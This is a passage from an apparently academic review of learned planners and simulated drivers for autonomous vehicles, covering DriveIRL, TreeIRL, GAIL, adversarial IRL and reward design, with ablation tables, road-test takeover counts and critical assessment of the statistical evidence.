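Training uses the sampled maximum entropy model, as in the US-101 study, with an extra factor in the loss. If $P(\tau^*)$ is the probability that the model gives to the target trajectory $\tau^*$, the loss for one scene is

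$$-\big(1 - P(\tau^*)\big)^2 \log P(\tau^*).$$

The extra factor, called focal loss, reduces the influence of scenes that the scorer already gets right. The factor is 0.81 when the scorer assigns the target a probability of 10%, and 0.01 when it assigns 90%. This helps because easy scenes dominate the recordings. For example, the car never moves in 29% of the recordings.

The target $\tau^*$ is the candidate closest to what the human did, after the researchers exclude any that might be unsafe. The data come from 556 hours of expert driving in central Las Vegas, and the researchers used three fifths of them for training. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2023) report in *DriveIRL* that Motional has released the data as part of nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners.

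To find out what each part contributes, the researchers retrained the scorer without it and ran the result in 1,000 closed-loop simulations of ten seconds each:

| Version | Collision rate | Rate of following within 1.5 m | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scorer | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| No time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| No distance or speed of vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
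| No continuity with past motion | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
| Human's exact trajectory as the target | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.553 |
| Possibly unsafe targets allowed | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.823 |

A rate of 0.001 is a single collision, so the differences between one, four and five collisions could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the increases to 55 collisions without time to collision and 36 with unsafe targets.

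The result for unsafe targets is more surprising, because the human drivers were not crashing. But the candidates only approximate what the human did, and the nearest one may clip a car that the human missed. If the researchers keep that candidate as a training target, the scorer learns to treat a collision as the expert's choice. Much of the scorer's caution therefore depends on a rule about which examples to learn from, just as Uber's planner depended on a hand-written penalty.

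Using the human's exact trajectory as the target made the ride much less comfortable. Phan-Minh and colleagues point out that such trajectories are never among the candidates the scorer ranks while the car is driving. The scorer may have learned to recognise the small irregularities of real motion, which don't help it choose between generated candidates.

On 3,000 further scenes, DriveIRL had a collision rate of 0.003 (about nine collisions) without the filter and 0.001 (about three) with it. The Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula published in 2000, had a rate of 0.005 (about 15). Learning was therefore only slightly safer than the simple formula, but it kept the car much closer to the human's position, with an average error of 2.35 against 4.48 for the formula.

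The first drives on the Las Vegas Strip were very short. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles and the safety driver intervened twice because of its behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 miles with no such interventions. Even if the filter had made no difference, a 6.9-mile drive would have had no such interventions about one time in five.

### Searching for better candidates

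DriveIRL generates candidate trajectories with much the same range of accelerations in every scene, and Tomov and colleagues found that most of these accelerations were usually inappropriate. Sometimes the safety filter removed every reasonable option before the scoring step. Their new planner, TreeIRL, generates its candidates with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used to look ahead.

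The search picks one of five values of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³, for each half-second of the next eight seconds. That allows about 150 billion sequences, too many to list. Each round of the search starts from the present and follows actions that have worked well so far or that it has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new state, it simulates the rest of the eight seconds with the Intelligent Driver Model and uses the resulting cost to update the averages for all the actions that led there. After 400 rounds, which took about ten milliseconds on a laptop, the planner extracts 100 trajectories, starting with the most visited branches.

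Engineers wrote the cost that guides this search. Its main terms are

$$0.05\,j^2 + 0.2\,a^2 + 0.1\,|v_{\max} - v| + 10\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v)^2\,[\text{collision}],$$

where $j$ is jerk, $a$ acceleration, $v$ the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ the speed limit and $v_{\text{lead}}$ the speed of the vehicle ahead. The bracket equals one if the car has reached that vehicle and zero otherwise. Other terms cover red lights and the gap to leave when stopping. Hitting a stationary car at 10 metres per second costs 1,000, while half a second of braking at 4 m/s² costs about 3. No driver's behaviour went into those prices.

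The scorer, which Tomov and colleagues trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, then picks the most human-like of the 100 candidates. By this point the search has mostly determined whether the car slows down, and the scorer refines how. Because the search leaves few candidates that involve a crash, the learned reward is even less informative about how much drivers would give up to avoid one.

Tomov and colleagues suggest that a learned reward could also replace the hand-written one inside the search. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already used maximum entropy IRL to fit the reward for a tree search.

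### When the light is about to turn green

Some recorded trajectories depend on events that nobody could have foreseen at the start of the recording. Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light, and it turns green three seconds into an eight-second recording. The candidate plan closest to the recorded trajectory waits for three seconds and then pulls away. In another recording that begins with the same view, the light stays red and the closest candidate doesn't move. The scorer has to choose between these plans using only the initial view, in which the light is red.

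Training on such pairs could teach the scorer that planning to drive off at a red light is human-like. It could also make the scorer favour staying put, which would make the car slow to move off. Tomov and colleagues report that in scenes with changing lights or a lead vehicle about to move, training on longer trajectories led to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving one kind of answer. Matching the whole trajectory treats the green light as part of the driver's plan, when she only responded to it. Maximum causal entropy corrects the same mistake in the level-crossing example.

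To fix this, they give early differences more weight when choosing the target, with the weight falling exponentially over time. If the weight halved every second, a difference at the start would count 16 times as much as one four seconds later. In both recordings the car is stationary for the first second, so both now lead to the same choice. Neglecting the later part of the plan does little harm because the car replans about ten times a second.

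The remedy may still make the planner less far-sighted. In simulation, TreeIRL began slowing down 0.43 seconds later than the human driver on average, compared with 0.14 seconds for DriveIRL. The search probably accounts for some of that delay, because tree search without the scorer was also late, by 0.31 seconds.

A similar problem arises when the human driver could see something that is missing from the model's input. *IGDrivSim* (2024) calls this the imitation gap. Its experiments limited what a simulated car could observe while leaving the human demonstrations unchanged, and behaviour cloning in particular then had trouble learning to drive well. The gap can also distort inferred costs, because a driver who slows for a pedestrian the sensors missed will appear to prefer driving slowly.

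In *Lab2Car*, Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) describe a failure that might have a related cause. On Motional's private track, a planner trained to imitate human trajectories repeatedly stopped and then kept planning to stay where it was. The researchers decided not to take it onto public roads.

### Crashes in simulation

Tomov and colleagues compared the planners in 7,051 simulated 20-second scenarios based on recordings from Las Vegas. These tests used a rebuilt version of DriveIRL with a different network for interpreting the scene, so the results don't measure the performance of the small 2022 network. "Tree search alone" uses the search's own first choice, without the scorer.

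| Measure | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Progress relative to the human | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Comfort | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Average distance from the human | 3.82 m | 3.53 m | 3.56 m | 3.75 m |
| Collision rate in 134 hard cut-ins | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Comfort in hard cut-ins | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

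The overall collision rates are rounded too coarsely to distinguish these planners. A rate of 0.01 could represent 36 to 105 collisions, so two planners with the same rate could differ almost threefold in collisions. A forecasting model trained only by imitation did clearly worse, at 0.05.

The hard cut-ins, in which a vehicle suddenly appears close ahead, are more informative. Tree search alone crashed in about 42 of them and TreeIRL in about 25, so the scorer seems to improve safety as well as comfort. The filter helped DriveIRL at least as much, cutting its crashes from about 46 to 21, but it also made its braking rougher. The difference between 21 and 25 is too small to say which of the two best planners is safer. Both still crashed in situations that human experts had driven through, presumably unharmed, although the other vehicles in the simulation can't brake to help, as real ones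 might.

### Miles between takeovers

On public roads, a safety driver took over whenever the car's behaviour seemed unsafe. The published rates and mileages imply these counts:

| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven autonomously | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
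| – for the vehicle ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| – for traffic lights | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| – for cut-ins | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Safety takeovers of all kinds were about twelve times less frequent with TreeIRL than with DriveIRL. Tomov and colleagues report a safety improvement of about two orders of magnitude, but that fits only the takeovers for a vehicle ahead, which fell from one every 2.57 miles to none in 268.4 miles. The true gain for those takeovers could be smaller, because a planner that fails once every 90 miles on average has about a 5% chance of driving 268 miles without a failure.

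The three named causes account for all of DriveIRL's takeovers but at most four of TreeIRL's 15. The other 11 or more had causes that the published categories don't identify.

Comparing TreeIRL with tree search alone is the fairest test of the scorer, since both use the same search and trajectory-smoothing software. With the scorer, the car drove 2.3 times as far between takeovers. Each system had only 15 takeovers, so the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is wide, from about 1.1 to 4.8, assuming that takeovers occur independently. The scorer probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

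Adding the safety filter, which involves no learning from drivers, increased DriveIRL's distance between takeovers almost fivefold. But testers also noted slow driving more often, once every 2.84 miles with the filter compared with once every 5.85 miles without it. For TreeIRL, they noted it once every 134 miles.

TreeIRL improved comfort much more in the testers' reports than in the cars' logs. Testers reported jerky driving every 2.83 miles with tree search alone and every 13.42 miles with TreeIRL. In the logs, sudden braking jolts came every 1.08 miles with tree search alone and every 1.11 miles with TreeIRL, and harsh braking came every 8.91 and 9.59 miles. Mild uncomfortable braking, however, was about half as frequent with TreeIRL. The scorer may have improved aspects of the ride that these measures don't capture, or the testers may have known which planner was driving and expected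 TreeIRL to do better.

Comparisons with DriveIRL are harder to interpret because the search isn't the only difference between the planners. Motional ran both versions of DriveIRL with Lab2Car, which turns a rough plan into constraints and solves for a trajectory that satisfies them, and ran the other two planners with a simpler smoother. This was reasonable engineering, since each planner got the software that had suited it better in earlier tests.

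The mileages are also small and unequal, with TreeIRL driving half of the total. If traffic was lighter on some of those extra miles, its rate would look better than it should. Results also seem to vary widely between road tests. DriveIRL with Lab2Car produced a braking jolt every 1.57 miles in a preliminary test of 40.8 miles and every 0.43 miles in the main comparison, a larger change than most of the differences between planners.

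All four planners controlled only the car's speed along its lane. The results therefore cover following, stopping and responding to cut-ins, but not choosing when to change lanes.

### Why the simulator missed the difference

Before the road tests, Tomov and colleagues ran the complete driving software through 717 difficult simulated scenarios. DriveIRL had a front-collision rate of 0.05 and TreeIRL 0.03. These rates gave no reason to expect a twelvefold difference on the road.

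Part of the explanation is that the simulator counts crashes, whereas the road test counts takeovers, in which a safety driver intervenes because a crash seems possible. When the researchers replayed the takeovers in simulation, they found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. They reasonably defend takeovers as a measure of how safe the car feels to a passenger, but a planner can reduce takeovers by braking earlier without preventing any crashes.

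Takeovers can also distort the comfort results, because the safety driver often brakes suddenly. The researchers think this is the main reason DriveIRL was more comfortable than TreeIRL in simulation but less comfortable on the road.

Human judgement can't explain the whole gap, though, because the gap also appears in the number of braking jolts, which a computer counted from the car's logs in the road tests. With tree search alone, switching from Lab2Car to the simpler smoother hardly changed the number of jolts per run in simulation, from 0.29 to 0.27, but on the road it raised the distance between jolts from 0.60 to 1.49 miles. Tomov and colleagues suspect a timing problem. The search runs several times while Lab2Car is still working on one plan, and each time it assumes that the car has already carried out the search's last command. As a result, a command to slow down gently has become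 a command to brake hard by the time Lab2Car catches up.

### Motional's later planners

Motional has since moved further from aiming only to resemble human driving. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes a planner that still generates and ranks trajectories, but trains its ranker for safety and comfort as well as human-likeness. It also uses reinforcement learning, with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. In July 2025, the company's chief executive, Laura Major, wrote in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* that the company was already testing its new AI-based software on the road.

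Motional and Uber launched a commercial driverless taxi service in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*). The service covers the Strip and downtown, which were also on the routes of the earlier road tests. In those tests, safety drivers took over from DriveIRL about every 1.4 miles and from TreeIRL about every 18 miles. The launch is weak evidence for a scorer trained only to pick the most human-like trajectory, because Motional had begun replacing both methods more than a year earlier.

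## Evidence from simulation: adversarial imitation of human drivers

In Motional's simulated cut-ins, the other vehicles could not brake to help avoid a crash, as real drivers might have. A simulator's results will hold on the road only if its drivers react like people. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, still call simulating such reactions a fundamental challenge, because popular simulators mostly move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories.

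Adversarial imitation aims to build better simulated drivers by training a policy until a classifier, called the discriminator, can't distinguish the policy's driving from human driving. The method grew out of maximum entropy IRL, and the discriminator's output serves as the policy's reward. This reward usually isn't the cost function that human drivers follow, although it can be mistaken for it.

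### From inferred costs to a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016) begin *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by questioning the need to learn a cost function, as IRL does, when the goal is only to drive like the expert. A cost function doesn't specify a car's actions, and turning it into a policy takes a further round of reinforcement learning.

Their alternative uses the occupancy measure of a policy,

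$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

which counts how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying these counts by the costs $c(s,a)$ and adding up gives the policy's expected cost. No two policies share an occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's measure behaves exactly like the expert.

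In these terms, maximum causal entropy IRL solves

$$\max_c \min_\pi \Big[\sum_{s,a} (\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,c \;-\; H(\pi) \;-\; \psi(c)\Big],$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, $H$ is the causal entropy and $\psi$ is a penalty that stops the cost function from overfitting. The solution is a cost function under which the expert does well and other policies do badly. Ho and Ermon prove that the best policy for that cost function also solves the problem in the opposite order:

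$$\min_\pi \Big[-H(\pi) + \max_c \Big(\sum_{s,a} (\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,c - \psi(c)\Big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum measures how far the policy is from the expert, and the choice of $\psi$ determines what counts as a difference:

- With no penalty, a cost function can make any difference arbitrarily expensive, so the policy has to match the recordings exactly. This is useless in practice, because most combinations of state and action never appear in a finite set of recordings and the policy would have to avoid them all.
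- If $\psi$ allows only weighted sums of listed features, with weights of length at most one, the inner maximum is the distance between feature expectations. The result is Abbeel and Ng's method with an entropy term.
- Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) allows any negative cost and sets $\psi$ to the average of $-c - \log(1 - e^{c})$ over the expert's data.

To see what the GAIL penalty does, write $c = \log(1 - D)$, where $D(s,a)$ lies between zero and one. The expert's average cost then appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

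$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_E[\log D(s,a)] + E_\pi[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on entropy. The first two terms are the usual score for a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a human produced a given state and action. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which doesn't affect the result.) With the best possible classifier, the score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence is zero only when they match.

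Training alternates between the two sides of this game:

1. Let the current policy drive in a simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it gives higher values of $D$ to human driving and lower values to the policy's.
3. Use $-\log(1 - D)$ as a reward and improve the policy with a small step of reinforcement learning.
4. Repeat with the new policy.

The policy drives during training, so it reaches the states that its own mistakes lead to. If it drifts towards the kerb, the discriminator can detect a position that human drivers rarely occupy, and the lower reward trains the policy to correct the drift. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, note that the worst-case error of behaviour cloning grows with the square of a drive's length, while GAIL's grows linearly.

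Adversarial imitation requires a great deal of simulated driving. Ho and Ermon tested it on physical control tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid walk, and it needed about as much simulated experience as learning the task from a known reward.

### Why the discriminator is not a cost function

For a given policy, the best discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

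Suppose human drivers spend 2% of their time less than one second behind the vehicle ahead. The reward for being that close then depends on how often the policy does it:

| Policy's share of time at short gaps | $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 1.10 |

States in which the policy matches human drivers receive a reward of 0.69. The reward therefore discourages tailgating when the policy does it too often and encourages it when the policy does it too rarely. It shows which way the policy should change but doesn't measure the human drivers' preferences, which are the same in all three rows.

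When the policy matches human driving everywhere, $D$ is 0.5 for every state and action, so an emergency stop earns the same reward as steady cruising. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward. A new policy trained on it, in a different car or on a different road, would earn the same reward for every manoeuvre. A positive $\lambda$ keeps the match slightly imperfect, so the discriminator still scores some actions slightly higher than others, but Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their nine tasks.

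### Simulated drivers on two Californian highways

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) applied GAIL to the NGSIM recordings of US-101 and Interstate 80. The policy sets a car's acceleration and turn rate ten times a second. Its 51 inputs include speed, position in the lane, and the distance and relative speed of whatever lies along 20 beams around the car. Three of the inputs are flags for a collision, leaving the road and driving backwards.

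They trained two networks with GAIL and two with behaviour cloning. In each pair, one network was recurrent, meaning that it carries information over from earlier moments. They also tested three simpler models:

- a fixed distribution of actions that ignores the traffic;
- mixture regression, an older form of cloning;
- hand-written rules, with the Intelligent Driver Model for following and a model called MOBIL for changing lanes.

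Each model drove one car through 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times per scene. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, except that a car about to hit the simulated one from behind could brake.

Behavioral cloning predicted position best for about the first two seconds, after which its errors built up and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) did better. Of the learned models, the GAIL policies had the lowest collision rates and spent the least time off the road. Only GAIL and the hand-written rules kept the car on the road for long stretches. The recurrent GAIL policy was the only model that changed lanes about as often as real drivers do.

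The collision rates probably make every model look worse than it is. The hand-written rules should never cause a collision, yet they had about the same collision rate as the recurrent GAIL policy. Kuefler and colleagues suggest that the recorded vehicles caused this, since they couldn't fully react when the simulated car left its original path.

The GAIL policy also differed from human drivers in ways that matter for a simulator. On straight road it kept making tiny turns left and right, and it rarely braked hard, although real drivers sometimes do. Kuefler and colleagues propose penalising the wobble with a hand-written reward. They acknowledge that the learned reward "may be quite different from the true reward function" of the drivers.

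### Many cars, added penalties and driving styles

A policy trained to drive one simulated car among recorded ones does badly when it controls the neighbouring cars too. A small error by one car pushes the next into an unfamiliar state, and the errors spread through the traffic. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, address this with parameter-sharing GAIL, in which one policy drives many cars during training. They added ten cars at a time, up to 100. As this policy took over more of the traffic, its accuracy declined much more slowly than the single-car policy's.

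This method assumes that all drivers have the same reward, and that each driver's reward depends only on the state and that driver's own action. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that real traffic violates these assumptions. A driver may want to change lanes only if nobody else is doing so, and people differ in how much they value a smooth ride. The assumptions are tolerable for simulating traffic, but they rule out the differences between drivers that someone studying motives would want to find.

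Their second extension, reward-augmented imitation learning, adds penalties to the discriminator's reward:

| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Collision | $R$ |
| At least 0.1 m off the road | $R$ |
| Braking at 3 m/s² or harder | $R/2$ |

If several events happen at once, only the largest penalty applies. In a smoother version, the penalty for leaving the road begins to rise half a metre before the edge, and the braking penalty begins at 2 m/s². The added penalties made all three events much rarer and brought the cars closer to their recorded positions over 20 seconds. As with Uber's planner, much of the safety came from a rule that engineers wrote. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that the relative sizes of the penalties reflect the designer's preferences, so the policy's aversion to crashes can't be attributed to the recorded drivers.

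GAIL alone also tends to blend different drivers' styles into one. A variant called InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, $z$, that stands for driving style, and rewards the policy for driving in a way that reveals its value of $z$. A later version, Burn-InfoGAIL, infers $z$ from a few seconds of a driver's past motion, so the simulated car continues in the same style.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this method on an oval track with four kinds of artificial drivers: aggressive, passive, fast with large gaps, and slow with small gaps. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the right speed and position over 30 seconds. Ordinary GAIL kept each driver's style for about ten seconds and then drifted towards an average. The test shows that the method can find styles the researchers built into the simulated drivers, but not that real drivers fall into a few stable types. Also, $z$ labels only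 a way of driving, so an impatient tailgater and an inattentive one would get the same label.

### Adversarial IRL and its theorem

Fu and colleagues set out to recover a usable reward from the same kind of game. Their method, adversarial IRL, builds the policy's own probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Maximising its total over a drive is the maximum causal entropy problem with $f$ as the reward. At equilibrium $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now implies $e^{f} = \pi_E(a \mid s)$, so $f$ keeps information that GAIL's discriminator loses.

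However, that information is only the expert's policy again. With no restriction on $f$, the result is $f = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. This is the function that failed to predict the driver's choice at the level crossing once the railway closed. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts,

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ depends only on the state and $h$ absorbs any potential shaping. They prove that, at the optimum, $g$ equals the expert's true reward up to a constant and $h$ equals the value function up to a constant. This requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that every action have one certain outcome, and that the chain of links described earlier connect all the states.

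If two state-only rewards explain the same policy, they can differ only by a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Neither reward depends on the action, so their difference can't either, and all the states that the driver could reach in one step from $s$ must have the same potential. Call these states linked. If chains of links connect every state, the potential is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a learned reward must be a function of the state alone if it gives the right policy under every possible set of dynamics.

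The researchers tested the method by changing the environment after training. In one task, an agent learned to reach a goal in a small maze, and they then moved the wall to block the old route. Only adversarial IRL with a state-only reward consistently found the new route. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the learned state-only reward crawled forward and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The original GAIL policy scored −59 and didn't move forward.

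These are better tests of a recovered reward than accuracy on withheld recordings, because the old behaviour no longer works in them. But the experts were computer policies, and Fu and colleagues had written the rewards themselves.

### Where traffic breaks the assumptions

A state-only reward can't penalise actions such as hard braking, which can seriously reduce performance. When Fu and colleagues restricted the reward to states in an ordinary imitation task with a running robot called HalfCheetah, the score fell from 1,840 to 892. An engineer could include the car's last acceleration in the state, but Kuefler and colleagues found that policies given their previous action relied on it too much and drove worse.

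Outcomes in traffic are also uncertain. In such cases, Fu and colleagues treat $f$ as an estimate from a single outcome, and their proof of exact recovery doesn't apply. The links between states that the theorem requires can also be missing, because drivers don't control the weather. If the weather is predictable, no state leads in one step to both a wet road and a dry one, so the theorem doesn't establish how the rewards on the two compare.

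Finally, the theorem applies to a single expert who has one reward and follows the maximum causal entropy model, whereas a highway recording, like the Pittsburgh taxi data, combines trajectories from many different drivers.

### Waymo's planner and simulated road users

In 2022, researchers at Waymo used a model-based version of GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, both to drive the car and to simulate the traffic around it. Ordinary GAIL treats the simulator as a black box and must estimate from noisy trials how each action affects the reward. Waymo's simulator is differentiable, so the training procedure can compute how a small change in steering now would alter the discriminator's output several seconds later.

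Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) built simulated road users in *Symphony*. They observed that policies trained by cloning or GAIL often collide or leave the road even when their training losses are low. Symphony therefore uses the discriminator during simulation as well as during training. It runs 16 versions of a scene in parallel, and every two seconds it discards the half that the discriminator rates least realistic and copies the rest.

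Repeated pruning favours behaviour that is easy to simulate, such as driving straight on. To keep the traffic varied, Symphony draws each vehicle's route at the start, in proportion to how often real drivers choose such routes, and pruning can't change that route.

Igl and colleagues point out that simulated road users trained this way all share the goal of looking realistic, whereas real ones have different rewards and don't cooperate in any general sense. When one simulated driver lets another merge, the merge may look just like a real one, but the driver yields because the recordings contain such merges. A human might yield out of courtesy or because the other car is bigger.

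Bronstein and colleagues trained the planner on recordings from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. A search over the road map picks a route, and a neural network then drives along it. The training loss combines the adversarial terms with behaviour cloning, which worked better than either alone. In simulation, the best policy performed nearly as well as the expert drivers overall.

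Bronstein and colleagues also tested routes that the expert hadn't taken. On the original route, the recorded movements of other vehicles can reveal where the expert went, as in the US-101 study. A new route removes these hints, but replayed vehicles would then drive into the planner's car because they can't react to it, so the researchers filled the scenes with Symphony's reactive road users. This is a stronger test of the planner, although it depends on simulated drivers trained in much the same way as the planner.

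Even so, Bronstein and colleagues say that any imitation model used for planning needs additional safety measures to enforce requirements such as avoiding collisions. They suggest that the model could propose trajectories for another part of the system to check.

### When an early crash pays

In most driving simulators, a collision ends the episode for the car involved. The policy then stops collecting rewards, so crashing raises its total reward if the remaining rewards would have been negative and lowers it if they would have been positive.

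Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, found a problem with the reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human produced the behaviour. The reward is negative when $D$ is below 0.5. This is usually the case for the policy's driving during training, because the discriminator can usually tell it from human driving. If $D$ is 0.12, each step earns about −2, and ten seconds of driving at five steps a second earns about −37 with their discount factor of 0.95. The policy can therefore get a higher return from a crash that earns −10 and ends the episode.

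An earlier version of the method added a constant of 5 to every reward. In this example, that raises the reward to about 3 per step and about 56 over ten seconds of driving, so the policy does better by staying on the road. But if a better discriminator gives the same driving a 0.1% chance of being human, the reward per step is about −6.9 before the constant is added and −1.9 after. The total is then −35, and the policy again does better by crashing. A stronger discriminator can therefore make a policy less careful, although a perfect imitation of human driving would still pass as human with either discriminator.

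Their solution is an offset that changes during training. In training round $n$, they add

$$c(n) = r_{\text{target}} - r_{\text{mean}}(n),$$

where $r_{\text{mean}}(n)$ is the average reward of the simulated drivers in that round. The average after the adjustment is always $r_{\text{target}}$, however good the discriminator becomes.

They tested this on two sets of drone recordings, INTERACTION and DeepScenario. The table gives averages over seven training runs, with position errors after ten seconds:

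| Model | Vehicles colliding, INTERACTION | Position error | Vehicles colliding, DeepScenario | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 13.98% | 10.28 m | 14.71% | 7.75 m |
| Earlier adversarial model, fixed offset | 1.38% | 8.51 m | 1.09% | 7.86 m |
| Earlier adversarial model, adaptive offset | 0.70% | 9.05 m | 0.67% | 7.79 m |
| New adversarial model, adaptive offset | 0.38% | 8.34 m | 0.38% | 7.09 m |

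The two middle rows isolate the effect of the offset. It cut collisions by about half on INTERACTION and by more than a third on DeepScenario, while the position error changed little. The new model also represents the scene differently, so the improvement in the last row can't all be credited to the offset. Position error is a poor guide to safety here too, since on DeepScenario cloning ended about as close to the recorded positions as the earlier adversarial model but crashed 13 times as often.

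Raising $r_{\text{target}}$ made the simulated drivers crash less, but beyond some point it also made them drive less like people. Konstantinidis and colleagues chose the values that best balanced the two, 33 for INTERACTION and 9 for DeepScenario. The simulated drivers' caution depends on this training setting, so the difference between the values is not evidence that the drivers in one dataset valued survival almost four times as much as those in the other.

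GAIL's usual reward, $-\log(1 - D)$, is always positive, and Kuefler and colleagues ended each simulation when the car crashed or left the road. Their policy could therefore collect more reward just by keeping the simulation going. In those earlier results, some of its advantage over cloning may come from this incentive rather than from the human recordings.

Konstantinidis and colleagues call their method adversarial IRL, but their discriminator is an ordinary classifier of observations and actions. It has no separate state-only part like Fu and colleagues' $g$, so the recovery theorem doesn't apply. Konstantinidis and colleagues use the learned reward to train a policy and don't claim to have found what drivers want.

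The trained policy transferred reasonably well to new places. After training on DeepScenario, which comes mostly from Germany, it had a collision rate of 0.51% on INTERACTION, which also covers China and the United States. That was almost as good as the version trained on INTERACTION itself, but the transferred policy was less accurate about where people would go, with a position error of 12.62 metres compared with 8.34, perhaps because driving habits differ between places.

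### Keeping the reward after training

GAIL discards the discriminator once the policy is trained. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the discriminator as a learned reward and replaces the policy with a planner. At every step, both during and after training, the planner samples many short plans, scores them using the learned reward and an estimate of the reward after each plan ends, and acts on the best ones.

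In one simulation experiment, a planner was trained on four demonstrations of a small vehicle driving to a goal 14 metres away, all starting within about a metre of the same point. In testing, the vehicle could start anywhere in a 40-metre square. The planner reached the goal from many more of these positions than a GAIL policy did, although its plans extended at most three metres ahead. Adversarial IRL with an ordinary policy failed to learn the task at all.

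So a discriminator's reward can be useful outside the data. The argument that it becomes flat assumes a perfect discriminator and a policy that matches the expert, and real training seldom reaches that point. But the task was about as favourable as possible. The vehicle was alone, and its expert was a computer policy trained to get close to a fixed point, which is a preference about states. A driver merging into traffic has no such simple goal, and the other cars respond to what the driver does.

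### Realistic driving and drivers' motives

Some uses of simulation don't require knowing drivers' motives. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) set out to estimate how often a self-driving system would come dangerously close to a collision in ordinary highway traffic. The researchers trained a set of GAIL models on NGSIM data to represent the range of human driving, then drew new drivers from that range for each simulation.

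Dangerous events are rare, so estimating their probability by plain simulation is slow. Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10% takes on the order of 100 million runs. O'Kelly and colleagues instead sampled difficult drivers and situations more often, then corrected for this in the final estimate. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events for the same effort. They acknowledge that the estimate is only as good as the model of normal traffic. If their simulated drivers braked hard as rarely as Kuefler and colleagues' did, the system under test would face too few sudden stops and look safer than it is. Fixing that lack of realism would require reproducing extreme behaviour more accurately, whatever the reasons behind that behaviour.

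Realistic driving is weak evidence that a model has recovered human preferences, because very different rewards can produce it. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who trained a driving policy entirely by having copies of it drive among each other for more than 1.6 billion kilometres. The training used a reward that the researchers specified and no human driving data. The policy nevertheless drove naturalistically and achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks.

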